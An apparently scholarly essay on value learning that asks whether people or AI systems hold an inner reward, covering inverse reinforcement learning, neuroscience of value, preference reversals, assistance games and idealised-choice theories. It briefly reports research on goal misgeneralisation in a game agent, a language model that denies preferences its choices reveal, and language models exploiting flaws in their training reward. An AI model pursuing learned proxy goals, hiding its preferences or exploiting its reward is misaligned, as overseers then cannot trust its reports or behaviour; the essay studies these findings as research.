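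In 2021, Hayden and Niv proposed a test that, as far as they knew, nobody had tried. If neurons encode value on a common scale, two offers of 0.05 ml of juice together should produce about the same response as one offer of 0.10 ml, even if the animal has never met the combination before. There is no reason to expect this match from neurons that only identify the offers.

They also argue that no measure of value in the brain could be independent of behaviour. Suppose that some neurons perfectly match the values inferred from a monkey's choices. To show that the neurons encode value and not just a readiness to choose, an experimenter would need a case where the two differ, but then the choices would no longer reveal the value. Behaviourists might welcome this, since it suggests that talk of value adds nothing to talk of choice. But the additivity test offers a way to avoid that conclusion,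 because it checks whether numbers estimated from some choices combine as amounts of value should, and they might not.

Hayden and Niv propose instead that animals learn directly which actions to take. In one well-known algorithm, the actor-critic, a "critic" estimates how good each situation is, and an "actor" makes an action more likely when its results are better than the estimate. Suppose four actions yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. The actor may end up with weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0. It then always chooses one of the best actions, but nobody could tell from its weights that the fourth action is as good as the third, or that the second is better than the first.

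People sometimes choose as if they had learned in this way. In an experiment by Palminteri and colleagues, which Hayden and Niv describe, people learned which of two options brought rewards more often, and which of two others brought punishments less often. When they later had to choose between the worse rewarding option and the better punishing one, they tended to take the punishing one. This could happen if they remembered only how each option compared with the average of its pair. Suppose the rewarding options are worth 0.75 and 0.25 on average and the punishing ones −0.25 and −0.75. A person who remembered only these comparisons would store 0.25 for the better option in each pair and −0.25 for the worse, and so would prefer the better punishing option to the worse rewarding one.

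An observer can't determine the level of value in each state by watching a demonstrator in one environment. In this experiment, the demonstrator doesn't seem to represent that level either. A realist who insists that one member of the equivalence class is the demonstrator's true reward may be attributing to her a level of value that she doesn't represent.

Still, something has to register that juice is better than no juice, or the actor would have nothing to learn from. Hayden and Niv concede that reinforcement learning models presuppose a reward signal in this sense, though not one with the consistency economists expect. So a reward could shape someone's habits without playing any part in her choices once the habits have formed.

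A swarm of bees makes good choices between nest sites even though no bee assesses every feature that matters. Potential sites differ in about 20 ways that matter to the bees, but a scout typically checks three or four of them, and not very accurately. If the site seems good enough, she returns and advertises it, other bees join her, and the groups supporting different sites compete for recruits. An IRL algorithm could still fit a reward over all 20 features to the swarm's choices. The nearest thing to a stored value is the number of bees supporting each site. That number influences the choice, but much of it comes from the competition between groups.

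### Altering the signal

An electric current could change the relative value of two juices to a monkey, so that one unit of grape is worth four of apple instead of three. It could also make the monkey's choices more erratic without changing the relative value. In the Boltzmann model, the first effect would be a change in the reward and the second an increase in the noise $\lambda$. Only a predictable change in relative value is good evidence that the monkey represents value internally, because interfering with almost any part of the choice process could add noise.

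Ballesta and colleagues (2020) found that a weak current in the orbitofrontal cortex raised the value of a particular offer and predictably shifted monkeys' choices towards it. *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* (2022) presents this line of work as a long-sought validation of the idea that choosing involves computing values. Other interventions have had less specific effects. *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* (2022) found that weak stimulation disrupted the comparison of two offers without altering the value of either. In *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* (2020), Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues used light to switch off the corresponding area in mice, which changed relative values erratically and made choices more variable.

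The results are mixed. *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* (2018) reports a negative finding for a neighbouring part of the region. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* (2023) notes that other studies of damage and inactivation conflict, and that several other brain regions carry value signals and affect choice when experimenters interfere with them. Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, point out that animals can make simple choices without the orbitofrontal cortex if they have experienced the values directly. They suggest that the region may represent the structure of a task, which an animal can use to predict value among other things.

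The stimulation experiments are a serious objection to Hayden and Niv, because attention or movement alone wouldn't easily explain why a current raises the value of one particular offer. But the experiments involve only a few juices, in a task the animals have practised for a long time. They give some support to the realist claim that brains can represent value and use it to choose, but much less to the stronger claim that a person has a single reward function covering her work, friends and coffee.

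### When the ranking depends on the question

If people consulted one stored value, different ways of asking about it should give consistent answers. In the early 1970s, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that they often don't. For example, a 90% chance of \$4 and a 20% chance of \$18 both pay \$3.60 on average. Many people choose the likely win over the long shot in pairs like this. But when asked how much each gamble is worth to them, the same people often price the long shot higher, perhaps at \$5, compared with \$3.50 for the likely win.

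No single ranking fits both answers. Someone who acted on these answers would swap the long shot for the likely win, sell the likely win for \$3.50 and then pay \$5 to get the long shot back. She would have the same bet as before and \$1.50 less.

According to Hayden and Niv, Lichtenstein and Slovic concluded that people construct their preferences when asked, rather than reading them off an internal value function. On this view, any consistency comes from the construction process, which may tend to produce the same answer. But the reversals don't rule out a stored value. She might have one and misreport it when she sets a price, because thinking about money draws her attention to the \$18. Or her price might be accurate and her choice distorted by the attraction of a near-certain win. A realist needs other evidence to decide between these explanations.

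The reversals threaten behaviourism about dispositions less, because they are fairly predictable. The woman has a stable disposition to choose the likely win and another to price the long shot higher. A behaviourist can describe both by letting the reward depend on whether she is asked to choose or to price, much as a complicated preference could explain why Sen's dinner guest takes a different apple when the menu changes.

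This preserves the fit but makes the reward less useful. An observer who has only seen her set prices can no longer predict what she will choose, and a friend who wants to give her one of the gambles has two rewards to go by. Clarke excluded far-fetched circumstances from his definition of preference, but neither choosing a gamble nor pricing it is far-fetched.

### Training rewards and learned goals

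Nobody designed the human brain, so nobody can look up its reward. A true reward exists most clearly in a typical test of IRL on artificial agents, where experimenters write down a reward, compute a policy from it and record what the policy does. But the program that produces the record may contain only the policy. The reward then explains where the demonstrator's behaviour came from, even though nothing inside the demonstrator represents it.

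The reward used in training can also differ from the goal an agent pursues afterwards. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a platform game in which it got a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ignored it and ran to the end, still avoiding the obstacles.

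An observer who watched only the training levels couldn't have told a reward for reaching the coin from a reward for reaching the end of the level. Moving the coin separates the two, as closing the road did for the woman who goes to the gym. It also shows that the training reward doesn't reliably predict what the agent would do elsewhere. But it doesn't show that the agent represents the end of the level as a goal, since a habit of moving right and jumping over obstacles would look much the same.

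To find out, researchers have to examine the network's internals. Mini and colleagues did this in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) for a related agent that had learned to look for cheese in a maze. They found eleven channels in its network that tracked where the cheese was, and they could partly steer the agent towards other places by altering them. This is close to the evidence needed to show that an agent represents a goal, although the channels encode where the target is and not how much it is worth.

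### The preferences of language models

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, are harder to interpret because they learn mainly by predicting text. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked whether such models nevertheless have coherent preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot, and made 23 models choose between pairs of them. They then fitted a utility with some random variation to each outcome, so that the probability of preferring outcome $A$ to outcome $B$ is

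$$\Phi\left(\frac{m_A-m_B}{\sqrt{v_A+v_B}}\right).$$

Here $m$ is an outcome's average utility, $v$ is the variance of that utility, and $\Phi$ turns the result into a probability using the bell curve. If two outcomes have average utilities of 1 and 0, each with a variance of 0.5, the model should prefer the first 84% of the time.

The utilities fitted larger models better. The largest had cyclic preferences in fewer than 1% of sampled triples, whereas a model that answered at random would have them in 25%. Larger models' utilities for gambles were also closer to the expected utility of the outcomes, as von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires. GPT-4o's choices between money now and money later fitted hyperbolic discounting better than exponential discounting, so the standard IRL assumption of exponential discounting would be wrong for this model as well as for people.

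*How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) shows that the language models' answers have a common structure. The paper describes its findings as a fundamental challenge to the idea that the models merely reflect biases in their training data, but the common structure could come from that data. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models have increasingly similar utilities, and they suspect overlapping training data is the reason.

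Models, like people, answer differently depending on how someone asks. From GPT-4o's choices, Mazeika and colleagues calculated that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, but they note that the same model may deny such preferences when asked directly. They also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, and the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility a little over 60% of the time. Utilities fitted to forced choices therefore help predict answers to open questions, but far from perfectly.

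They presented each pair in both orders and pooled the answers, which may also hide some inconsistency. Pooling is a sensible way to cancel a preference for whichever option comes first, but it would make a model that always picked the first option look indifferent between all the options.

Mazeika and colleagues looked for an internal representation of utility by training linear probes, which are simple formulas that predict an outcome's utility from the model's internal activity while it processes a description of that outcome. The probes were more accurate in larger models, and in the largest they predicted preferences almost as well as the fitted utilities did. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that the models represent utility.

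That conclusion goes further than the evidence. A model's internal activity contains much information about what a sentence means, such as whether it concerns money or deaths, and how much or how many. A probe could combine these facts into a utility that the model never computes. One check would be to train a second probe on the same activity to predict somebody else's preferences, such as a particular politician's. If it did equally well, the first probe's success would be little evidence about the model's own preferences. A better test would be to change the supposed utility of one outcome inside the model and see whether its choices change across many comparisons. *How AI Systems Think About Education* mentions work that alters models' behaviour by intervening on their internal representations, so such experiments seem feasible.

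The models in the 2025 study are far less capable than today's. If preferences have kept getting more coherent with scale, current models should have even more coherent ones. But coherence alone wouldn't show how a model produces its answers, since the look-up agent is perfectly coherent.

### Inferring rewards from language models

Developers often fine-tune a language model to maximise the score that a separate program, the reward model, gives to its responses. IRL researchers have tried to recover that reward from the trained model's behaviour. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two small models (70 million and 410 million parameters) to avoid toxic language. They then looked for a reward function that gave higher scores to the trained models' responses than to toxic ones.

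The inferred rewards classified comments as toxic or not with about 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger. When the researchers used them to train new models, toxicity fell about as much as it had under the original reward. In the 70-million-parameter model, for example, the probability of a toxic response fell from 12.4% to 6.2%, compared with 6.7% under the original reward.

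The inferred rewards were slightly more accurate than the reward that had trained the models. That is useful for a toxicity filter, but a perfect copy of the original reward would have made the same mistakes. The algorithm seems to have learned partly about toxicity itself, from examples the researchers had already sorted, and not only about what the models had learned to pursue.

Joselowitz and colleagues also found eight rewards that performed similarly well but gave very different scores to the same kinds of text. They regard this variety as a strength because it might reflect differences in human preferences. But they trained the demonstrator on a single reward, and the eight rewards came from different stages of one run of the algorithm, so it's hard to see how the variety could reflect anything about people.

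Later work treats the ambiguity as a problem. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, infer a probability distribution over rewards and check whether it narrows as evidence accumulates. *Learning from Failures* (2025) concentrates on pairs of responses for which the inferred reward is wrong or uncertain, which shrinks the set of rewards that fit. Both methods help show when the inferred reward is uncertain. A narrow distribution can still be wrong, because it depends on the features and the rule of choice that the researchers assumed.

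Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, get closer to the original reward. They compare the trained model $\pi_E$ with the model before training, $\pi_0$. The training method rewards high scores but penalises large departures from the old model, and if it works perfectly, the reward for giving response $y$ to prompt $x$ is

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_E(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}+c(x),$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty and $c(x)$ is an unknown number for each prompt. With $\beta=1$, if training doubles the probability of a polite reply and halves that of a rude one, their rewards differ by $\log 4$, or about 1.39. This is the log-policy reward again, measured relative to the old model. Because each whole response counts as one action with no later steps, there is no future value to subtract, and the missing number for each state becomes a missing number for each prompt.

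The rewards Beigi and colleagues inferred had a correlation of at least 0.89 with the real ones. Models trained on the inferred rewards were about as good as the originals, winning between 48% and 52% of comparisons. We would expect this from the formula when the assumptions about training are nearly true.

But the formula gives a reward for any pair of models, however the second came from the first. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) shows that the log probabilities of a model trained only to copy example responses can be read as a task reward plus potential shaping. Its method extracts a useful reward from a model that never received one in training. So a successful extraction doesn't show that the model was trained on a reward, let alone that it represents one.

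Beigi and colleagues say they aim to find the objective that a model has internalised. The internal features they analyse, however, belong to a separate network that they trained to compute the inferred reward. From the language model itself, they needed only its responses. They also say they don't need the exact training reward, only one that explains how behaviour changed and helps them correct it. An instrumentalist would accept that, and the corrections did reduce the models' tendency to exploit flaws in the reward while keeping other abilities within 3% of the original. But these results leave open what the language model itself represents.

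### Preferences and biases in a complete diagram

In a comment on *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020), Steven Byrnes asked whether it would help if scientists could trace every causal connection in the coffee drinker's brain. He guessed that Armstrong would say no, unless the scientists also had a rule for picking out the preferences, beliefs and biases. That is roughly Armstrong's position. A causal diagram shows which parts affect which others, but the parts aren't labelled "preference" or "bias", and we could assign those labels in many ways.

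Suppose a program stores the number 3 for coffee and 8 for tea, and always takes the drink with the lower number. If the numbers are costs, coffee is the better choice and the program always makes it, but if they are rewards, tea is better and the program always chooses wrongly. This is the same ambiguity as in the doubly negated pair, and it remains even though we can see the stored numbers and the rule that uses them.

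A functionalist would answer that the number's causal role determines what it represents, and for this program that seems right. Anatomists likewise didn't need a label on the heart to work out that it pumps blood. Raising the number for a drink makes the program less likely to take that drink, which is what a cost does. Nothing else in the program responds to the number, so the claim that the program really wants tea differs only in its choice of word.

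We can add a second part to the program that totals the stored numbers of the drinks taken so far and tries small changes to the program's code to make the total grow faster. Eventually it finds the instruction to take the lower number and reverses it. It's then natural to say that the number was a reward all along and that the original instruction was a mistake. Yet before the repair, raising the number for tea would have made the program less likely to choose tea, as in the simpler version, so an experimenter who altered the number and watched the next choice would have taken the number for a penalty. A variable's causal role can still settle whether to call it a reward, but only if we look at its role in the whole system, including how the system corrects itself.

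The coffee drinker is a harder case because more than one of her mental states could count as her preference. Her craving responds to the smell of coffee and usually determines what she drinks. Her intention to stop responds to her doctor's advice and leads her to ask colleagues to hide the coffee. The craving is her preference if a preference is whatever determines what she chooses in the moment, but the intention is her preference if a preference is whatever guides her plans and her attempts to change her behaviour. A complete diagram would show both roles, but a functionalist would still have to decide which one "preference" refers to. That decision is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe, though one such assumption might cover many people and choices.

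In Armstrong's optimistic scenario, a few labelled examples, such as being told that anchoring is a bias, are enough for an algorithm to understand what psychologists and novelists write about human motives and to tell other biases from preferences. In his pessimistic scenario, preferences and biases rely on so many of the same mental processes that the examples don't generalise. Moral concern for purity, for instance, seems to reuse part of the emotion of disgust. Language models can now discuss biases much as people do, which makes it look more plausible than it did in 2020 that an algorithm could understand such writing. But an algorithm could learn how people use the word "bias" even if the brain doesn't separate biases from preferences in the same way.

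Another commenter suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. If the same preferences lie behind both but the biases differ, any difference between them must come from bias. The coffee drinker drinks four cups and approves of drinking none, so by this method the drinking, the approval or both are biased. To call the drinking the mistake, we still have to assume that approval is less biased, and approval has its own biases because people also approve of things to look good.

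Armstrong thinks that anchoring is formally very close to a taste. A person whose social security number ends in high digits offers more for chocolate, and so does a person who loves chocolate. In the brain, both influences might simply add to the offer. But people tend to treat the two differently once they find out about them. Someone who learns that the digits raised her offer will probably want to change it, whereas someone who learns that she loves chocolate because her grandmother gave it to her probably won't. This gives us a reason to call the first influence a bias and the second a taste, but the reason lies in how each person would choose if she knew more.

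## Idealised choices as an alternative target for value learning

In the usual approach, a machine tries to learn a reward that a person has and the machine lacks. A machine that is supposed to help people may not need to do this. It could instead predict what they would choose if they knew more, and act on the prediction. For example, it might predict that someone would lower her offer for chocolate once she knew that the digits of her social security number had raised it, even if it didn't know how much she loves chocolate. The machine would then be trying to learn a set of choices, most of which she will never make.

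### A reward that only the human knows

The clearest formal statement of the usual target comes from Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They describe what researchers now call an assistance game, in which a human and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward,

$$R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta).$$

Here $s$ is the state, $a^H$ and $a^R$ are the two players' actions, and $\theta$ is a parameter that encodes what the human wants. Before the game starts, chance picks $\theta$ from a distribution that both players know, and $\theta$ then stays fixed. Only the human observes it. Because the robot's payoff is the human's actual reward, it does best by learning about $\theta$ while it helps. The robot doesn't adopt her tastes, so if she wants coffee, it should bring her some without wanting coffee itself.

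In one example, a woman and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to her, between 0 and 1, and a staple is worth $1-\theta$. She goes first and can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot watches, then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose $\theta=0.49$, so she slightly prefers staples. Alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. But if she did that here, a robot that assumed she was choosing as she would alone would infer only that $\theta$ was below 0.5. It would act on the average of 0.25 and make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, she loses 0.02, but the robot then makes 50 of each, worth 50. If each responds optimally to the other, she makes one of each whenever $\theta$ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55.

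A person who knows that a robot is learning from her has a reason to teach it, which ordinary IRL does not model. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues take $\theta$ as given, and later work keeps that assumption in much larger games. Earlier studies used around ten possible values of $\theta$ or fewer, whereas *AssistanceZero* (2025) describes a game with about $10^{400}$. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), the human still knows the objective from the start.

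Real people may not fit this description. In the game, $\theta$ fixes the value of every outcome, including those the human has never considered, and nothing she learns can change it. In *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009), the philosopher David Sobel imagines that he would love pineapple if he tasted it but has no desire to try it. He has hardly observed how much he values it. In 2019, Chan and colleagues studied a version of the game in which the human discovers what she likes by trying things. This version allows for Sobel's case, but each option still has a fixed value. The gym member who ranks exercise first before she joins and last afterwards is a harder case, because these games discount by a constant factor and so no fixed $\theta$ can produce both rankings.

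### A prediction about what someone would choose

To define the alternative target, we need a menu $M$ of options and an idealisation $I$, which is a specified improvement in the chooser's condition, such as learning certain facts or having a month to think. The target is

$$P_I(x\mid M),$$

the probability that, after the improvement, she would pick option $x$ for herself as she is now.

The words "as she is now" are there because the improved person may have different needs. In a LessWrong post about such theories, crazy88 and a co-author give the example of someone who wants to see a film. She should look up when it starts, but a fully informed version of her would already know and have no reason to look it up. Philosophers therefore often ask what the improved person would advise the actual person to do.

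Peter Railton proposed in 1986 that a person's good is what he would want himself to want if he were fully and vividly informed and made no errors of reasoning. In "Dispositional Theories of Value" (1989), David Lewis held that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance, where valuing something means desiring to desire it. Michael Smith's *The Moral Problem* (1994) links reasons for action to what we would want ourselves to do if we were fully rational. These accounts owe much of their appeal to cases like one in Loeb's "Full-Information Theories of Individual Good" (1995), in which someone wants to see a man hanged until he learns that the man is the defence attorney, not the accused.

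In AI alignment, the best-known version comes from Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. In one example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that giving Fred box A wouldn't really help him, and explains why in several ways. One is that Fred wanted "the box containing the diamond", which attributes a desire to him. Another is that he would have chosen box B if he had known where the diamond was, which mentions only a choice. The full proposal is for a machine to act on what humanity would wish for "if we knew more, thought faster" and were more the people we wished to be. In a mailing-list message that June, Yudkowsky pointed out that the original mathematics of expected utility deduces wanting from deciding, not the reverse.

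Paul Christiano worked out a related idea, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls indirect normativity. *Indirect decision theory* expresses this idea by defining the utility of a possible world as how good the speaker would judge that world to be after an idealised process of reflection. Christiano (2012) thought his version, in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, was the first precise specification of a goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences, but he didn't regard it as an adequate solution.

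The argument that this target needs no inner reward has four steps:

1. A helper can decide what to do for someone if it knows what she would choose after a suitable idealisation.
2. There is a fact about what she would choose.
3. That fact doesn't depend on her having a reward inside her.
4. So a helper can have a target even if people have no inner reward.

Step 3 seems right for idealisations that consist of giving someone information. Another post by Christiano, *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, describes a table that lists what a human would do after any sequence of observations. He thinks nobody knows how to get from this table to a reasonable account of what the human wants. But the table already includes what she would choose after someone told her about the digits or box B. A look-up agent has such choices too, if its table has rows for what people tell it.

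Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is no obstacle here either, because every planner-reward pair that fits the whole table makes the same prediction about what she would do after learning a fact. The helper therefore doesn't have to choose between the pairs.

This advantage disappears if the idealisation involves more than new observations. A commenter on crazy88's post suggests separating a person's values from her beliefs, replacing her beliefs with the machine's and rerunning her decision process. Someone about to drink a glass of bleach, thinking it is water, would then refuse it. But this requires the machine to distinguish her beliefs from her values. Telling her what is in the glass would get the same result without requiring that distinction.

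### Whether there is one fact about what she would choose

A surgeon can tell a patient that 90 in 100 people survive an operation or that 10 in 100 die. Both statements give the same information, but in experiments, people chose surgery more often after hearing the first. So there may be no single answer to what a patient would choose "if she knew the risks".

We can get a more definite answer by specifying the wording, the time of day and everything else that might affect her. There is then a fact about what she would choose, or at least about how likely she is to choose it. Yudkowsky calls it "spread" when an extrapolation leaves several outcomes possible, as when someone has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. There can still be a right answer when there is spread, just as a weather forecaster can be right that there is a 30% chance of rain. But each specification has its own answer,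 and someone has to say which specification matters.

Sobel (1994) argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that the full-information approach is unworkable. One of his objections is that a person's outlook changes over time, so she has many idealised versions, and they may disagree. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist describes someone who knows that if she marries, she will prefer to be single, and if she stays single, she will prefer to be married. Knowing what she would prefer in each life gives her no stable standard for deciding between them.

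crazy88 and the co-author suggest using a parliament, an idea they take from Bostrom. A machine would simulate versions of the person from different times and with different histories, and let them vote and trade votes. Suppose two versions slightly prefer to live in Detroit and a third strongly prefers Salt Lake City. Detroit wins a simple vote, but the third version might win by giving up its votes on other questions. The outcome therefore depends on who has a seat, what else is on the agenda and which trades the rules allow. A parliament can produce a definite answer, but that answer belongs to the person together with its constitution.

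These objections show that step 2 is true only after we have specified the idealisation in much more detail than "if she knew more". There can still be facts about idealised choice, but the same person can have many idealised choices, all of them real dispositions.

### Whether the order of information matters

If new facts change only what someone believes, the order in which she learns them needn't matter. Suppose she starts with even odds that a job will suit her. One fact multiplies the odds by 4 and another halves them. She ends with odds of 2 to 1 whichever fact she learns first.

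But when experiences change a person's tastes, their combined effect may depend on their order. Consider a woman deciding between a village and a city, who gives quiet a weight of 3 and company a weight of 4. A month in the village adds 2 to the weight on quiet. The city caters to every taste, so a month there doubles whichever weight is already larger. If she tries the village and then the city, she ends with 10 for quiet and 4 for company, and chooses the village. If she tries the city and then the village, she ends with 5 for quiet and 8 for company, and chooses the city.

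Sobel thinks full information requires experiences of this kind, because we can't properly evaluate some lives without living them, and living one can prevent us from experiencing another without bias. A person might live each life with no memory of the others and then get all her memories back. But he objects that remembering a life from a very different point of view may not be enough to judge it fairly, and that the process might drive her mad. After experiencing far better lives, she might also decide that her ordinary self would be better off dead.

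Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, questions whether the ideal adviser is possible. In a review of her article, Norlin (1995) explains that choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness changes who is choosing, unlike choosing between licorice and peach ice cream. To appreciate both lives fully, an adviser would have to be so changeable that she might have no personality of her own on which to base a preference. Norlin thinks Rosati shows that such a person is hard to imagine, not that she is impossible.

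Norlin also points out that these arguments apply only to full information. We could ask instead what someone would choose if she knew as much as she was capable of knowing. This makes the adviser a recognisable person, but it doesn't remove the effects of order, because the woman in the example can easily spend a month in each place.

A more direct reply is to act only when different orders lead to the same choice. Yudkowsky builds something like this into his proposal, which gives weight to wishes where the extrapolation "converges rather than diverges". In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he describes superposing the possible reflective equilibria of the whole species. Even ten pieces of information can arrive in 3,628,800 orders, so a machine would have to test a sample of them. When the orders lead to different choices, as they do about the village and the city, the machine would have no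 recommendation. That seems acceptable if the woman can live well in either place, since she can decide herself, but it is more of a problem if the machine has to act and the stakes are high.

### Whether choosing the idealisation is a normative assumption

*On the limits of idealized values* lists several kinds of idealisation, including full information, vivid acquaintance with the facts, a long process of reflection and the elimination of biases. The last clearly depends on deciding what counts as a bias. A helper that asks what the coffee drinker would choose without her biases must decide whether to remove her craving or her guilt about it. That decision requires the kind of normative assumption that idealised choices were supposed to avoid.

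The philosopher David Enoch argues that even idealising a person's information needs a justification, although it looks more neutral. Sobel (2009) describes Enoch's analogy with a watch. We have reason to check the battery because the watch is supposed to track the time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, we wouldn't have this reason to check it. Similarly, if a person's desires make things good for her, it is unclear why we should improve the desires before consulting them.

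Sobel answers that information gives the chooser a more accurate idea of what she is choosing. To find out which ice cream someone likes best, we might let her cleanse her palate between flavours and vary the order in which she tastes them. We can have good reasons for these precautions without already knowing which flavour should win. Sobel adds that someone who wanted to rig the result would be unlikely to choose a procedure whose outcome is so hard to predict.

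This reply works well for ice cream, bleach and boxes, where the new information concerns the options, but less well when the idealisation changes the person. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred wants to kill Steve. Fred says this is because Steve hurts people, but the real reason is that he hates Steve. Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who doesn't hate. Yudkowsky predicts that Fred would be horrified by his plan if his hatred faded, and concludes that Fred's volition doesn't include the killing.

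We could also predict what Fred would choose if his moral beliefs faded and the hatred remained. Nobody would want a machine to use that prediction, but Fred's dispositions support both. Yudkowsky prefers the first on the grounds that Fred himself wishes to be less hateful, and that a volition should contain only what its owner would want it to contain. This assumes that a wish about one's own character should count for more than a stronger desire to kill. According to Sobel, Smith argued that theories which base reasons on desires can't justify giving second-order desires this priority.

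We also cannot always settle the matter by asking which procedure a person would approve of after going through it. Fred might be glad afterwards whether the machine removed his hatred or his scruples, so both procedures could pass the test. The same problem arises in less dramatic cases, such as deciding whether to consult someone when she is calm or when she is in love.

So the word "suitable" in step 1 of the argument contains a normative assumption. A helper that uses idealised choices must assume which conditions make a choice authoritative, whereas Armstrong and Mindermann's helper must assume which of a person's choices are mistakes. People may find it easier to agree that a chooser should know what is in the glass than to agree on a complete list of human biases, and they can write down the conditions and debate them before any machine acts.

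crazy88 and the co-author offer another defence. They treat idealised choice as a way for a machine to learn what is valuable to someone, not as a definition of value, so it needs only to be reasonably accurate. This answers Enoch, because it makes sense to improve a watch that tracks something. But it also means there is something else for the idealised choices to track. It needn't be a reward inside the person, since it could be whatever is in fact good for her, but then idealised choice is a source of evidence and no longer the target.

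### Whether the idealised choice is still hers

Rosati also questions whether a person's fully informed self has the authority to advise her. A person's good should connect with what she cares about, and her informed self may care about other things. For example, to understand how a woman's bluntness hurts her friends, her informed self must be able to empathise with them. If the actual woman lacks empathy, the advice may not move her. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate and hears that an imaginary chocolate-obsessed version of her recommends the pie.

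Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies to Rosati by treating a person's ideals as part of her motivational system. A blunt woman who would like to be kinder already has some reason to listen to a more empathetic adviser. Tubert, in *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons*, argues that such advice depends so heavily on the actual person's psychology that the only reasons it can give her are her own. But neither reply helps much if the woman has no wish to be kinder and the adviser reaches her conclusions by acquiring new emotions. Sobel, quoted in Murphy (1999), makes the difficulty more general by remarking that the limitations that full information removes also shape our capacity to value things as we do.

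Yudkowsky's idea of "distance" suggests a practical limit on extrapolation. An extrapolation is short if the person would readily agree with it once it was explained, and long if she would find it incomprehensible. He thinks people acting on a friend's behalf should rarely go beyond short distances, and should defer to a friend who has heard the argument and still disagrees. He doesn't apply the same limit to a very powerful machine, because he thinks helping someone fulfil a catastrophic wish would not be much better than murder.

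We can also test a short-distance rule, which we can't do with a rule about what a customer would choose if she knew everything. An experimenter can tell a customer about the digits and see whether she lowers her offer, as the machine predicted.

### The inner rational agent and choice-based welfare

Some economists hope that removing errors from people's choices will reveal consistent preferences. Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden argued in 2016 that this approach treats a human being as an inner rational agent trapped in a faulty psychological shell, and that psychology gives no reason to think such an agent exists.

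In a standard example from this debate, a cafeteria customer takes whichever of cake or fruit is at the front. He could know everything about both desserts, reason perfectly and still find whichever he sees first more tempting, since logic doesn't require a dessert's appeal to be independent of its position. Asking what he would choose with full attention and perfect self-control therefore may not reveal a true preference between them.

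The objection applies to anyone who expects idealisation to produce a utility function. It needn't trouble someone who wants only a prediction, because "he would take whichever was at the front" is a good one, even though it gives the customer idealised choices without an idealised ranking of cake and fruit. A machine that must maximise something needs more than those choices. The commenter on crazy88's post acknowledges that it would be difficult to derive a coherent utility function from an accurate but messy model of how a person decides.

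Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel published a theory in 2009 that does not need the hidden utility function. They describe each choice by its menu and "ancillary conditions", such as the order of the options or the time at which the person chooses. Option $x$ is unambiguously chosen over option $y$, written $x\,P^*\,y$, if the person never picks $y$ when $x$ is available, whatever the conditions.

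This relation has no cycles, even if her choices look inconsistent, and we can prove this without assuming anything about her psychology. Suppose that $x\,P^*\,y$, $y\,P^*\,z$ and $z\,P^*\,x$. If she had to choose from all three, $x$ would rule out $y$, $y$ would rule out $z$, and $z$ would rule out $x$, leaving her nothing to choose. But she has to choose something, so the cycle is impossible.

The drawback is that many options can't be ranked against each other. Cake and fruit have no ranking because the customer sometimes chooses cake over fruit and sometimes fruit over cake. If he always takes a fresh cake over a stale one, the fresh cake still ranks higher. A canteen manager could rely on that ranking but would need another reason to put the fruit first.

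Bernheim and Rangel allow an analyst to discard choices if there is evidence that the chooser misunderstood the options. For example, American visitors to Britain may look left before stepping into the road, although the traffic comes from the right. It would be absurd to conclude that they want a car to hit them. Discarding such choices is a modest idealisation, but it still requires a judgement about what the chooser misunderstood. The more choices the analyst discards, the more the ranking depends on the analyst's reasons for discarding them. An analyst who discards few choices can say little about the cafeteria, but discarding many risks assuming an inner rational agent again.

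### A represented drive that its owner rejects

Kent Berridge's research on "wanting" and "liking" shows why looking for something real inside the person might not give the helper what it needs, even if this seems safer than relying on idealised choices that depend so much on the idealisation.

Rats lick their lips when they taste sugar and gape when they taste something bitter, much as human babies do. Berridge and his colleagues used these reactions to measure liking. They found that rats whose brains had lost nearly all their dopamine no longer fed themselves but still licked their lips at sugar. In another experiment, amphetamine injected into the nucleus accumbens, a brain region, made rats work harder for sugar when a cue reminded them of it, but did not make them lick their lips more. So the system that makes an animal pursue something is at least partly separate from the one that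 makes the animal enjoy it. Berridge and Terry Robinson use this separation to explain addiction. They propose that drugs make the wanting system abnormally sensitive to cues, so an addict can want a drug more and more without liking it more.

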